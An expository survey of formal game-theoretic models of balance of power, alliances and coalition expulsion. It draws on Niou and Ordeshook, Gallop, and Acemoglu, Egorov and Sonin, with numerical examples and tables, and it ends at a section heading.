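In their 1991 article, Niou and Ordeshook used the two equilibria to restate a long argument between realists and neoliberals. Neoliberals think that international institutions and shared economic gains allow states to cooperate under anarchy. Niou and Ordeshook matched the balance of power to the realist view and collective security to the neoliberal one. If collective security holds, every country's sovereignty is safe, so each can pursue the largest absolute gain without worrying about who gains more, and the trade in the last example becomes harmless.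 Either system can exist among the same selfish actors with the same resources, depending on what the actors expect of one another. This makes the disagreement much less sharp, because neither side has to be wrong about human nature.

The two equilibria are not equally robust, however. In game theory, an equilibrium is strong if no group of players can do better by abandoning it together. Collective security fails this test. If nobody holds half the resources, some group is powerful enough to take resources from the rest, and its members can all hope to gain by breaking the agreement together. Niou and Ordeshook thought that institutions, through the many smaller forms of cooperation in the world economy, help to hold the agreement in place. They added that collective security is also not necessarily perfect, so the actors may not want to carry out the threat to punish.

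The 1994 article gives a more precise condition. The agreement holds firmly if there are at least four essential actors. It holds only weakly if there are three, or if actors accept threats one after another rather than all at once. In a weak equilibrium, no actor gains by breaking the agreement, but at least one would do equally well by breaking it.

The case with 120, 100 and 80 units has such a tie. Actor 1 proposes to actor 3 that they threaten actor 2. Actor 3 will have 80 units if it agrees and 80 if everyone keeps the peace, so it has no reason to accept and little reason to refuse.

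The order of acceptance matters for a related reason. Suppose a threat needs three members and the proposer has asked two others to join. If the two must answer at the same moment and each expects the other to refuse, neither can gain by accepting, because one acceptance is not enough. If they answer in turn and the first accepts, the second knows this and alone decides whether the threat goes ahead. A conspirator would therefore do well to approach partners privately and one at a time, while a rule that everyone must declare at once would help keep the peace.

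Defenders also seldom know how willing their partners are to fight. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models a state that may challenge an order defended by a great power and any number of partners, where each defender's cost of war is known only to itself. Partners may leave the fighting to others, or they may doubt that the others will fight. Which of these problems weakens deterrence depends on how far the great power dominates its coalition. A great power that has more to gain from war deters better, but its partners contribute less. The great power's dominance also determines whether a larger or more capable coalition strengthens or weakens deterrence.

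The model of Wolford and colleagues differs from the five steps in many ways, and it does not refute the result for four or more essential actors. It does suggest that the result depends more on full information than on the size of the group. An actor in Niou and Ordeshook's game knows that the punishment will come, whereas real governments rely on analysts to guess whether it will.

### Alliances among some of the actors

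Most of diplomatic history falls between a world where every country threatens others and one where none does. In their 1994 article, Niou and Ordeshook define an alliance as a set of countries that follow collective security strategies towards one another but not towards outsiders. Allies do not threaten each other and punish any member that does, but they may threaten outsiders.

They derived the necessary and sufficient conditions for a system of such alliances to be stable. Contrary to common assumptions, some winning coalitions, including some minimal ones, cannot form alliances. For example, actors 1 and 2 in the three-actor case are a minimal winning coalition, but actor 3 can counter any pact between them with a better offer.

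Alliances among smaller states can be stable, and a system can be stable without splitting into two blocs. Only particular countries can act as balancer, the state that joins whichever side is weaker. Traditional writers often gave this role to Britain and explained it by geography or temperament. In the formal account, a country's resources relative to those of the others determine whether it can be the balancer. Whether the members of a victorious alliance would then expel one another is a separate and harder problem.

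### What the result rests on

Three assumptions carry most of the weight in these results, and each can fail on its own.

Primary threats depend on the rule that the game ends when an actor holds exactly half of all resources. After actor 1 reaches 150 in the division 150, 70, 80, actors 2 and 3 can only just contain it, provided that both fight with everything they have. The game treats this division as final. If there were any chance that actor 2 would hesitate or that actor 1 would find another unit of strength at home, actor 1 would be well placed to start a war from 150, and actor 3 would be more reluctant to help anyone reach it.

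Strong risk aversion keeps partners from gambling on their survival. Suppose actor 1 proposes to actor 3 that they destroy actor 2 and finish with 180 and 120 units. Actor 1 would then be predominant, but actor 3 thinks there is a 90 percent chance that actor 1 would leave it in peace. Accepting would give actor 3 an average of 108 units, compared with the 80 it has now. In the model it refuses, because no gain is worth a chance of elimination. If a government accepted such a bet, the barrier that keeps any actor from gaining more than half of the resources would disappear. Governments have taken worse bets, and the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Germany looks rather like actor 3 accepting the proposal.

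The last assumption is that strategies are stationary, meaning an actor's plan depends only on the current division and the current threat. This lets actor 1 foresee that the circle of counteroffers would bring it back to the same place. It also rules out grudges, gratitude and reputation, so actor 3 can betray a partner in one round and be just as attractive a partner in the next. Removing this assumption would probably help collective security, since actors that remember past rounds can punish for longer, but it would also allow many more equilibria and make the predictions vaguer.

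The prediction that the smallest of three actors keeps exactly what it has depends on all three of these assumptions, but the broader claim that essential actors can respond when others threaten them probably requires much less.

### Disputes that nobody can settle with a payment

In every case so far, a threatened actor that finds no better partner can still settle by transferring resources. This works because the actors are competing for units of resources, and some number of units will satisfy the attacker that matters. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) gives a reason to doubt that three actors can always settle this way.

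Gallop starts from the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys lives and property, so two states that know each other's strength can always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They go to war only if one of them is hiding something or cannot be trusted to keep an agreement. Gallop added a third state and kept everything else as favorable to peace as he could. His actors know everything about one another, and any agreement they reach is enforced perfectly. These assumptions favor peace more than those of Wagner or of Niou and Ordeshook.

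The actors disagree about a policy, which Gallop represents as a point on a line. Each has a favorite point and loses more the further the outcome is from it. A neutral mediator proposes a point, choosing one that keeps the peace if any exists. Each actor then accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others, and if only two are fighting, the third may join. Chances of victory are proportional to strength. The winner sets the policy at its favorite point, and everyone who fought suffers a loss from the fighting itself.

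His formulas produce war even among three equally strong actors, for example when their favorite points are 0, 0.1 and 1 and their costs of war are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.35.

- If actor 1 attacks actor 2, the policy ends at 0 or 0.1 with equal chances. Actor 1 expects to be 0.05 away from its favorite point and pays 0.05, a total loss of 0.10. It will reject any proposal above 0.10.
- If actor 3 attacks actor 1, the policy ends at 1 or 0 with equal chances. Actor 3 expects to be 0.5 away and pays 0.35, a total loss of 0.85. It will reject any proposal below 0.15.
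- In each war the remaining actor stays out, because joining would cost it more than it could expect to gain.

No point on the line is both at most 0.10 and at least 0.15, so somebody attacks whatever the mediator proposes.

If actor 3's cost of war is slightly lower, at 0.30 instead of 0.35, it becomes willing to join a war between actors 1 and 2. Actor 1, expecting a fight among all three, will then accept anything up to about 0.42, and actor 3 will accept anything from 0.20 upwards. The mediator has a wide range of settlements to choose from, and there is peace. Actor 3's greater willingness to fight prevents the war, much as actor 2's readiness to change sides protects the victim in Wagner's game.

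The example is also odd in that actor 1 attacks the neighbor with which it almost agrees. It does so because a war between those two would settle the policy near actor 1's favorite point without actor 3 taking part. In reality, actor 3 would still have its whole army and would be unlikely to accept the policy as settled. Gallop's result depends partly on the assumption that a war between two actors is final for the third.

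War is also rare in his model. Of the 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and preferences that he simulated, 75,051, or about 1 percent, led to violence. This share depends on the values he chose and is not an estimate of how often real disputes cannot be settled peacefully. Violence was more common when preferences were further apart and less common when strengths were more unequal. The second result is at odds with the view that balance brings peace. As real-world evidence, Gallop cites records of militarized disputes, in which the chance of escalation to war is 0.02 with two parties and 0.15 with more than two. Some of that gap may arise because serious disputes attract more parties.

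The objection does not apply directly to the division of resources. Gallop acknowledges this limit and gives the partition of Poland among Prussia, Austria and Russia as a dispute that his model cannot represent. When three actors with full information and reliable commitments divide a good, a peaceful division always exists. For example, if two actors stake what they hold and win in proportion to their strength, an actor 1 with 40 units facing an opponent with 25 has a 40 in 65 chance of holding all 65. That is worth 40 units on average, the same as it started with, so losses from fighting leave it worse off.

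In Niou and Ordeshook's game, a threatened actor can transfer 30 units to the leader without changing the third party's holdings. A policy concession cannot be confined to one actor in this way, because moving the policy towards actor 1 moves it away from actor 3. Gallop's example is Pakistan, whose government faced bombings by the Pakistani Taliban if it cooperated with the United States and more American drone strikes if it did not.

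Alliances could restore some of the safety. In Gallop's main model, three actors at war each fight alone, whereas Niou and Ordeshook's coalitions pool their strength. When Gallop gave allies a bonus for fighting together, a small bonus changed little, a medium one made wars rarer but drew in more participants, and a very large one removed the risk of war.

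## Coalitions whose members may turn on one another

Suppose four actors have power 20, 11, 7 and 3. The leader has just under half of the total, and the other three have 21 combined, so they could defeat it together. But the actor with 11 would then face partners with only 10 combined, and could remove them too. The actors with 7 and 3 foresee this and prefer to leave the leader alone. The leader cannot recruit anyone either, because it outweighs any two of the others and would turn on its allies next, so all four actors remain.

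Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, used this example to explain a theory about juntas and ruling parties. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin developed the theory in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2006; journal version 2008). They had governments without strong institutions in mind, but thought the same considerations matter between states, where nobody can enforce promises either. In Niou and Ordeshook's models, allies can stop a partner from becoming too strong by adjusting how they divide the victim's resources. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's theory, allies cannot make such adjustments because each actor's power is fixed.

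### Groups that can hold together

A coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition with more than half of a group's power is winning within that group and can expel everyone else. Expelled actors lose everything and cannot return, and the victors do not absorb their power. Once nobody wants another expulsion, the remaining actors form the ruling coalition and divide the spoils in proportion to their power. An actor with 5 units of power in a ruling coalition with a total of 12 gets 5/12 of the spoils. Every actor therefore wants to be in the ruling coalition, with partners whose combined power is as small as possible.

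The game proceeds in rounds.

1. Chance picks a member of the group, which proposes a coalition that includes itself.
2. The members of the proposed coalition vote one after another.
3. If those in favor have more than half of the group's power, the coalition expels everyone else and a new round begins among its members.
4. If the proposal fails, chance picks a member that has not yet made one. The game ends when every member has failed, or when the group votes to stay as it is.

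A promise made in one round does not bind anyone in the next, so before voting to expel a rival, an actor has to consider whether its partners will expel it afterwards.

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both winning within it and self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself but is not circular, because it can be applied first to single actors and then to larger coalitions. A single actor is self-enforcing, since there is nobody else to expel it. A pair is self-enforcing only if its members have equal power, because otherwise the stronger actor has more than half of the pair's power and can expel the weaker one.

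A coalition of three can often hold together. If three actors have power of 40, 35 and 25, any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner. The weaker one therefore refuses to take part, so all three remain. This argument fails only if one actor outweighs the other two combined. In an earlier version, *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) inferred that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

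### Finding the ruling coalition

Acemoglu and colleagues also approached the problem without a game, by stating four axioms that any rule for picking a ruling coalition should satisfy.

- **Inclusion.** The rule always picks at least one coalition, and its members come from the existing group.
- **Power.** The coalition is winning within the group.
- **Self-enforcement.** If the coalition were the whole group, the rule would pick it again.
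- **Rationality.** If two coalitions are both winning and self-enforcing, the rule does not pick the one with more total power.

The last condition follows from the actors' preferences. Two winning coalitions always share a member, because each has more than half of the power. Any shared member gets a larger fraction of the spoils in the weaker coalition, and the weaker coalition's other members would rather be included than left out. Everyone in the weaker coalition therefore prefers it, and together they have enough power to impose it.

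Acemoglu and colleagues proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Under this rule, power goes to the self-enforcing winning coalition with the least total power among those smaller than the whole group. If there is no such coalition, nobody leaves. As long as no two coalitions have exactly the same total power, the game has the same result in every subgame perfect equilibrium, whoever makes the first proposal.

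In a system of four actors with resources of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the leader cannot win alone because half of the total is 11. The other three have 12 together, and their coalition is self-enforcing because its strongest member has 5 and the other two have 7 between them. No trio that includes the leader can last, since 10 is more than any two of the others have together. The three weaker actors therefore expel the leader. In the opening example, the weaker actors also outweighed the leader, but their strongest member had 11 against its partners' 10, so they could not trust it.

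When four players have 41, 35, 14 and 10 units of power, the strongest cannot win alone, because the others together have 59. Every winning pair includes the strongest player, which would then expel its partner, so only trios can be stable.

| Trio | Total power | Strongest member against the other two | Self-enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 35, 14 | 90 | 41 against 49 | Yes |
| 41, 35, 10 | 86 | 41 against 45 | Yes |
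| 41, 14, 10 | 65 | 41 against 24 | No |
| 35, 14, 10 | 59 | 35 against 24 | No |

The coalition against the leader never forms, because the actor with 35 would dominate it afterwards. The two strongest actors need a third to keep the peace between them, and they choose the weaker candidate, the actor with 10. This gives the leader 48 percent of the spoils, compared with 46 percent if they chose the actor with 14. They expel the actor with 14, which would have been safer with less power. If it had only 9, they would expel the actor with 10 instead.

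An actor in this position might therefore want to throw away some of its weapons. Acemoglu and colleagues raised this possibility but left it for later work. The actor could throw away only so many, because the third partner needs more than 6 units. Otherwise the leader would outweigh the other two and the trio would collapse.

### What happens to the leader

The strongest member of a ruling coalition can lose its place by becoming stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues gave an example with five actors whose power is 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The ruling coalition consists of the actors with 2, 20 and 21. If the strongest actor's power rises from 21 to 40 and nothing else changes, the actors with 10, 15 and 20 expel it. It now outweighs any two possible partners combined, so none of them can trust it.

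A leader is in the greatest danger with just under half of the resources. Suppose the leader does not outweigh all the others combined, but would if the weakest were removed. Then no smaller coalition that includes the leader can be self-enforcing, so either the whole group stays together or the others expel the leader. The leaders in groups with resources of 20, 11, 7, 3 and 3, 4, 5, 10 both meet this condition, but the leader with 20 is safe and the leader with 10 is expelled. How close each leader is to half does not explain the difference.

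Having nearly equal resources does not protect actors from expulsion either. Suppose five actors have 62, 61, 60, 59 and 58. The three weakest have 177 of the 300 and can trust one another, so they expel the two strongest. When actors are nearly equal, Acemoglu and colleagues found that only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing, each size being one more than twice the previous one. A group of seven lasts because any majority that expelled the others would have four, five or six members, and three of them with more than half of its resources would then expel the rest.

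Self-enforcing groups survive small changes in their members' power, but under majority rule, adding or removing a single member always breaks them. Acemoglu and colleagues used this result to interpret the Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, 28 died in that period, 17 of them executed by decision of the Politburo itself. Suppose a self-enforcing group has members with power 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. If any of the four weaker members dies, the member with 20 can remove everyone else. If the member with 20 dies, the three weakest expel the member with 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compared this second case to 1953, when Stalin's colleagues arrested Beria, the head of the security ministries, four months after Stalin died.

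They chose the five numbers to illustrate their argument, and nobody can measure the power of Politburo members, so the resemblance does not test that argument. They also acknowledged that rivalry between two factions could explain one of the purges they discussed. Still, the example shows how a seemingly unimportant death could set off a purge.

Requiring more than a bare majority does not necessarily protect more actors. If three actors have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, all three survive under majority rule. If a coalition instead needs 58 percent of the power, the actor with 4 units can no longer expel the actor with 3 when only those two remain, because it has only 57 percent of their combined power. The two can therefore trust each other, and with 7 of the 12 units, just over 58 percent, they can expel the actor with 5.

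### Expulsion or payment

In the 1986 model, every actor in the distribution 41, 35, 14, 10 is essential, so all four can survive. The actor with 14 could give 9 units to the actor with 41, which would then hold exactly half of the total, and keep 5. Without such transfers, the actor with 14 loses everything. In the distribution 3, 4, 5, 10, the actor with 10 could also save itself in this model, for example by giving 6 units to the actor with 5, which would then hold half of the total.

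The two theories can also disagree about which actor is in danger. If one unit moves from the smallest actor to one of the largest in the earlier division of 100, 100, 90 and 10, the tie breaks and the division becomes 101, 100, 90 and 9. The smallest actor is still inessential. Under the rules of Acemoglu and colleagues, however, the two largest actors need a third partner and prefer the one with 9 to the one with 90, so the actor with 90 is eliminated.

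Which result applies depends on whether an actor can hand over its strength. A state can cede a province with its people and mines, but a general cannot easily transfer his officers' loyalty. Polborn and Polborn, whose model also excludes payments, mention an extension by Fan (2019) in which actors can destroy some of their own power to become credible allies.

A third family of models allows actors to take part of one another's resources but gives the victim less protection. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) defines a pillage game as one in which any coalition can rob any weaker coalition, at no cost and with certainty. A coalition's power depends on what its members own, so a raid can change who can rob whom, and one cannot list in advance what each coalition could win.

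Jordan looked for a stable set of divisions, meaning that no successful raid leads from one division in the set to another, and some raid leads into the set from any division outside it. Every stable set is finite, and Jordan showed that one can also interpret its members as the divisions that nobody wants to upset after working out what would follow.

With three actors, 100 units and power equal to total wealth, the set consists of (100, 0, 0), (50, 50, 0) and (50, 25, 25), in any order. At (50, 25, 25), the actor with 50 and one of the actors with 25 could easily rob the other. But the actor with 50 would join only if it gained something, and with more than 50 it could then take everything its partner had. The partner refuses for the same reason as the weaker actor in an unequal pair.

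The division 50, 35, 15 is not in the set, although it is resource stable in the 1986 model. In a pillage game, the actor with 35 can rob the actor with 15 while the leader does nothing. In the 1986 model it could not, because the leader might join the victim. In the more hopeful of Horowitz's two cases, bystanders protect even a victim they do not need. Much of the disagreement about weak actors therefore comes from different assumptions about what bystanders do.

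Unequal fighting ability makes the weak even less safe. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, studied three actors who contribute different amounts to a coalition's power regardless of their wealth. Such a game has at most one stable set. When power adds up linearly, a stable division in which all three actors own something exists only in special cases.

Transfers can also endanger the actor making them. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, Jordan considered land that would produce more under different owners. If the current owners gave it up, they might lose the power to make the new owners compensate them, so they block the transfer even though everyone could gain from it. The payment to the leader in the 1986 model avoids this problem because the payer makes it to survive and expects nothing in return.

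### Promises that last for a while

In *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2*, Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin applied the concept of self-enforcing coalitions to the European powers. They found that even temporary binding agreements make a minimal coalition possible and a large one unstable.

The trio with 40, 35 and 25 shows why this could happen. The actor with 35 refuses to help expel the actor with 25 because it would be expelled next. If a treaty could protect it for ten years, it would receive 35/75 of the spoils, or 47 percent, during that time instead of 35 percent. If it cares enough about those ten years, it signs, and the actor with 25 is no longer protected by its refusal. Wagner's finding about binding agreements is consistent with this.

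Khovanskaya and colleagues used the model to illustrate the long coexistence of the major European powers after the Congress of Vienna in 1815 and the realignment that led to war in 1914. The long coexistence is hard to reconcile with the rules of the 2008 model, under which five actors can hold together only if the strongest outweighs the second and third combined. Otherwise, the top three would expel the others. It is not clear that any power was that far ahead in 1815. The period included the Crimean War and the wars over German unification, so "coexistence" means only that the great powers survived.

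### Allies who fight anyway

Everything so far rests on the rule that the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn replaced certainty with a contest success function, a formula that turns the strengths of the two sides into their chances of winning. If the attackers have strength a and the defenders have d, the attackers win with probability

aᵐ / (aᵐ + dᵐ).

The stronger side wins more reliably as m increases. The losers leave the game, and any two survivors of unequal strength will fight each other if m is greater than 1.

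Suppose again that three actors have resources of 40, 35 and 25, and that m equals 2. If the actors with 40 and 35 attack the third together, they have a 90 percent chance of winning. They then fight each other, and the actor with 35 has a 43 percent chance of winning. Its overall chance of taking everything is 39 percent, more than the 35 percent of the spoils it would get in peace. The actor with 40 has a 51 percent chance, compared with a 40 percent share in peace. Both therefore agree to the attack, although each knows that the other will turn on it.

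If m is 8, the stronger side almost always wins, and neither the actor with 40 nor the actor with 35 can find a willing partner. But the actor with 35 can attack the actor with 40 on its own. The actor with 25 would have preferred peace, but once the attack begins, its chance of being the last survivor is 3 percent if it stays out and 6 percent if it joins the attacker, so it joins. The attacker ends up with everything about 90 percent of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this out by requiring a majority to agree to any expulsion.

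Polborn and Polborn found that three actors rarely stay at peace, and only when all three differ substantially in power and m is neither too low nor too high. This result depends on actors caring only about their average gain. If no gain is worth a chance of elimination, as Niou and Ordeshook assume, the actor with 35 rejects the 90 percent attack and all three survive. Making war costly has a less certain effect, since it might also persuade the two victors to live in peace, which would make the first attack more attractive.

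### Suspicion as a source of strength

Governments often ally with states they distrust. In the 1980s, Saudi Arabia and its smaller neighbors financed Saddam Hussein's war against Iran while forming an alliance among themselves as insurance. He invaded Kuwait in 1990. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) models two allies who face an outside enemy and may also fight each other.

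Each of the three actors divides its resources between production and fighting. A side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on fighting. The winners take the losers' remaining resources, and allies divide them according to what each contributed. With some probability, the alliance collapses and all three actors fight separately. Niou and Zeigler call this probability the degree of rivalry.

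Allies who distrust one another arm more heavily, because their weapons also protect them from each other. This counteracts allies' usual reluctance to contribute to a common fight. If each of the three actors starts with one third of all resources, the formulas give the following results.

| Probability that the allies fight each other | Probability that one or both allies defeat the outsider | Expected payoff of each ally (total resources = 1) |
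|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0.123 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 1/2 | 56% | 0.123 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.111 |

Niou and Zeigler call the rise in the middle column the alliance paradox. The rise is less surprising in the bottom row, where the alliance is gone and the 67 percent is the chance that either of two separate fighters wins. In this example, some rivalry raises the allies' payoffs by barely more than 1 percent, though Niou and Zeigler write that it raises them considerably. The outsider always does worse when its enemies distrust each other.

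The possibility of betrayal burdens the weaker ally more. In one example, the allies have 0.46 and 0.29 of all resources and a 50 percent chance of fighting each other. The stronger one devotes 35 percent of its resources to fighting, and the weaker one 45 percent. This makes weak actors careful about bandwagoning, the political science term for siding with the strongest. When three actors have 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 of all resources, one of the weaker actors prefers to ally with the other even if the chance of betrayal is 50 percent, compared with 25 percent if it allies with the strongest. It joins the strongest only when the strongest is very unlikely to betray it, for example when the chance is 5 percent, compared with 95 percent for the other weak actor.

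Niou and Zeigler cite Zeigler's earlier work on civil wars as evidence that distrust does not prevent alliances. In that work, about 75 percent of rebel alliances joined groups that had fought each other before or were ideological opponents. Those alliances also made the civil war more likely to start again.

The model does not explain when allies turn on each other, because the degree of rivalry is fixed in advance. In the trio of 35, 14 and 10, the danger comes from the power of the actor with 35. Niou and Zeigler could give the same three actors any probability of betrayal, including zero. They also assume that if the alliance collapses, neither member can then ally with the outsider, which rules out the change of sides that saved the victim in Wagner's game.

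## When the threshold is not one half

In the Niou, Ordeshook and Rose model, an actor with 51 of 100 units cannot lose. This conclusion assumes that the larger side always wins, that every member of a side fights with all its strength, that a unit of strength is worth as much in attack as in defense, and that a side's strength is the sum of its members' resources, wherever they are and whether or not they fight at the same time. Dropping just one of these assumptions moves the threshold, sometimes by a lot.

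Below, s is the leader's share of all resources, so the other actors together hold 1 − s. The formula for uncertain battles, the law of attrition, and the results of the named models come from the literature. The thresholds and numerical examples follow from the stated assumptions by simple algebra and are not published findings.

### When the stronger side can lose

The contest success function that Polborn and Polborn used for allies also fits a leader that fights everyone else at once. Its chance of winning is

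P = sᵐ / (sᵐ + (1 − s)ᵐ),

where m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, worked out which axioms lead to formulas of this family. The key one is independence from irrelevant alternatives, which roughly means that the relative chances of two contestants depend on their own efforts and not on a third party's.

| Leader's share | Chance of winning, m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
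|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

A leader with exactly half the resources always has an even chance of victory, and near that point each extra percentage point of resources adds about m percentage points to that chance. At ordinary values of m, the chance rises gradually around one half. For a leader with 51 percent to win 99 times in 100, m would have to be about 115. The formula approaches the sharp threshold of the basic model as m grows without bound.

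The share of resources a leader needs therefore depends on how much risk it accepts. If it wants a 90 percent chance of beating the rest, it needs 90 percent of all resources when m is 1, 75 percent when m is 2 and 63 percent when m is 4. Niou and Ordeshook's actors accept no risk of elimination. If battles were uncertain, that preference would stop even a leader with 90 percent of resources from attacking a united opposition, and it would stop the opposition from attacking the leader.

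One half still has some significance for actors that care only about their average result. If m is above 1, fighting all the others raises the leader's average holdings only when it has more than half of the resources. With m equal to 2, a leader with 60 percent would hold 69 percent on average after the war, while one with 40 percent would hold 31 percent. If m is exactly 1, the war doesn't change anyone's average holdings.

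Skaperdas also derived a second common formula, in which the chances depend on the difference between the two efforts, not their ratio. Both formulas give equal sides equal chances, but only the difference formula depends on the scale of the efforts. Under the ratio formula with m equal to 2, a side with 40 units against 60 has the same 31 percent chance as a side with 4 against 6. One can set the difference formula to give 31 percent for 40 against 60 as well, but it then gives 48 percent for 4 against 6, because the gap is only two units. Under the difference formula, a leader's share of the total is therefore not enough to work out its chances.

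Decisiveness also determines how much an alliance helps against a stronger actor. Suppose a leader with 40 units faces two others with 30 each. If the two join forces, the leader wins 40, 31 or 16 percent of the time when m is 1, 2 or 4. If all three fight separately for the same prize, the leader wins 40, 47 or 61 percent of the time. So when m is 1, uniting does not change the leader's chances, and checking a strong actor through coalitions depends on strength being fairly decisive.

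### Opponents who hold back

Return to the rule that the larger side wins, but suppose that the other actors commit only a fraction c of their resources against the leader. The leader then prevails if s is greater than c(1 − s), which means

s > c / (1 + c).

If the others commit all their resources, the threshold is one half. If they commit half, it is one third, and if they commit a quarter, it is one fifth. Conversely, to outweigh a leader with share s of the total, its opponents have to commit more than s/(1 − s) of their resources, which is two thirds against a leader with 40 percent and nine elevenths against one with 45 percent.

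The leader may also have to hold back resources for garrisons or other borders. If it commits a fraction b, its threshold is c/(b + c). When both sides commit the same fraction, the threshold is again one half, however small the fraction is.

Threatened actors may hold back when the others can win without them. Suppose five actors have 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. The four smaller ones have 180 against the leader's 120, so any one of them can stay at home and the other three will still win. Each is tempted to be the one that stays, which is called free riding, but if two do so, the leader has the larger army. This temptation did not arise in the division 150, 50, 50, 40, 10, where the defense needed all four smaller actors. In this respect, a defense with units to spare is less dependable than one that needs every member.

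Snyder's *Alliances, balance, and stability* cites Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser's 1966 article on the economics of alliances as the seminal work on free riding among allies. The idea is that an ally pays for its own soldiers but shares the protection they provide, so it spends less on them than would be best for the alliance as a whole.

In one example, a leader commits 40 units against three allies with 20 each, and m equals 1. Each ally loses whatever it spends on the war and keeps the rest only if the allies win. If each ally chooses its contribution for its own benefit, each spends about 4 of its 20 units, and the allies win 23 percent of the time. If they could commit to a common rate, each would spend nearly 8, the allies would win 37 percent of the time, and each would be better off on average. A single state with all 60 units would make the same choice as the three allies under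 a binding agreement, so dividing resources among several owners weakens their side even when none of them wishes the others harm.

Some of this restraint comes from the assumption that war spending is lost, since an ally that spent everything would have nothing left to protect. But Niou and Zeigler found that allies arm more heavily when they fear one another.

### Waiting, joining the stronger side, or balancing

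A third state can choose which side to join, or stay out, as well as how much to contribute. Kenneth Waltz held that balances of power tend to form regardless of what states intend. Powell put this and other common claims about states under threat into formal models in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and found that many did not hold. He distinguished several ways to respond to a threat, including shifting resources the state already controls and drawing on other states' resources through an alliance.

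Powell's model of alignment has three states. When one attacks another, the third can wait, join the attacker or join the victim. Joining the stronger side makes it more likely to win, but leaves it with a stronger partner afterwards. Joining the weaker side has the opposite effects. If it waits, it avoids the first fight but may face the winner alone. Powell found no general tendency to balance, according to Özgüler's summary in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (2013).

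The familiar three-actor example shows how easily the best choice can change. Suppose actor 1 has 40 units, actor 2 has 35 and actor 3 has 25, and actor 1 attacks actor 2. Let m equal 2, and let winners divide a loser's resources in proportion to their own strength. The numbers below are actor 3's average share of the final prize. They illustrate the trade-off and do not come from Powell's book.

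| What happens after the first fight | Actor 3 waits | Joins the victim | Joins the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The losers' resources disappear, and the survivors fight each other | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| The winners absorb the losers' resources, and the survivors fight each other | 10% | 23% | 22% |
| The winners absorb the losers' resources, and the survivors live in peace | 25% | 29% | 30% |

Actor 3 does best by waiting in the first row, balancing in the second, and siding with the attacker in the third, although the division of resources is the same in all three. To choose correctly, it would need to know what conquest yields and how its partner will behave, and a government facing a sudden war often has to guess at both. The margins are also small, and in the last row a single percentage point separates rescuing the victim from helping to destroy it.

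In the basic model, a state that waits while the leader conquers another is certain to be eliminated later, so its only sensible choice is to oppose the leader. When the outcome of battles is uncertain, a bystander can hope that the other two states will exhaust each other, or that the leader will lose and the winner will leave it alone.

Other formal work supports the same conclusion. Güner's *An Evolutionary Game Analysis of Balancing and Bandwagoning in Unipolar Systems* models a world with one superpower as a game in which successful strategies spread over time. Depending on conditions, the other states may all balance against the superpower, all side with it, or split into two camps. Shirkey and Savic (2017) modeled balancing alongside buck-passing, which means leaving others to do the resisting, and applied the model to Western Europe in the 1930s. That decade, several East European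 states aligned themselves with Germany. Snyder thought this record did not support the view that states mostly balance, though he added that the decade was hardly typical.

### An advantage for the defender

Attackers often need more strength than defenders, because defenders know the ground, fight from prepared positions and have shorter supply lines. Suppose an attacker needs more than d times the defender's strength to win. The single threshold then splits in two. The leader is safe from everyone else combined if 1 − s is no more than d times s, and it can conquer everyone else if s is more than d times (1 − s). This gives

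- safe at or above s = 1 / (1 + d),
- able to conquer all above s = d / (1 + d).

| d | The leader is safe from | The leader can conquer all above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |

If d is 2, a leader with between one third and two thirds of all resources can neither conquer the rest nor be conquered by them. Three equal actors would then all be safe without alliances, and so would five if d were 4. This makes much of what the balance of power is supposed to do unnecessary.

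Small actors do not necessarily benefit, however. In the division 40, 35, 25 with d equal to 2, actors 1 and 2 can still overrun actor 3, because 75 is more than twice 25. No other pair can conquer anyone. Actors 2 and 3 together have 60 units and would need more than 80 to take anything from actor 1 by force. Actor 3 therefore cannot tempt actor 2 away with a share of actor 1's resources, as it could in the basic model.

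The attackers also have less to fear from each other. In the first section, actor 2 turned down a treaty that would have left it with 45 units against actor 1's 55. With d equal to 2, actor 1 would need more than 90 units to conquer actor 2, so actor 2 can safely sign. A strong defense makes conquest harder and so removes the mutual suspicion that protected actor 3.

The first row of the table shows the opposite case, in which d is below 1, the attacker has the advantage, and the two thresholds cross. With d equal to 0.5, a leader with 40 percent of resources and the coalition of everyone else can each conquer the other by striking first, so neither is safe and both have reason to hurry. One half is now the midpoint of a range of shares in which the side that strikes first can win.

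*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that a shift towards the offense does not always make states worse off. In its model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and then decide whether to attack. They do best when the defense has a strong advantage, since attacking is difficult and a small arsenal is enough to deter it. They do worse when the offense has a strong advantage, because war is likely, but they do worst somewhere in between. A plausible reason is that deterrence in the middle range is still possible but takes heavy arming. The model has only two states, so it leaves out who would come to whose aid.

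### Opponents beaten one at a time

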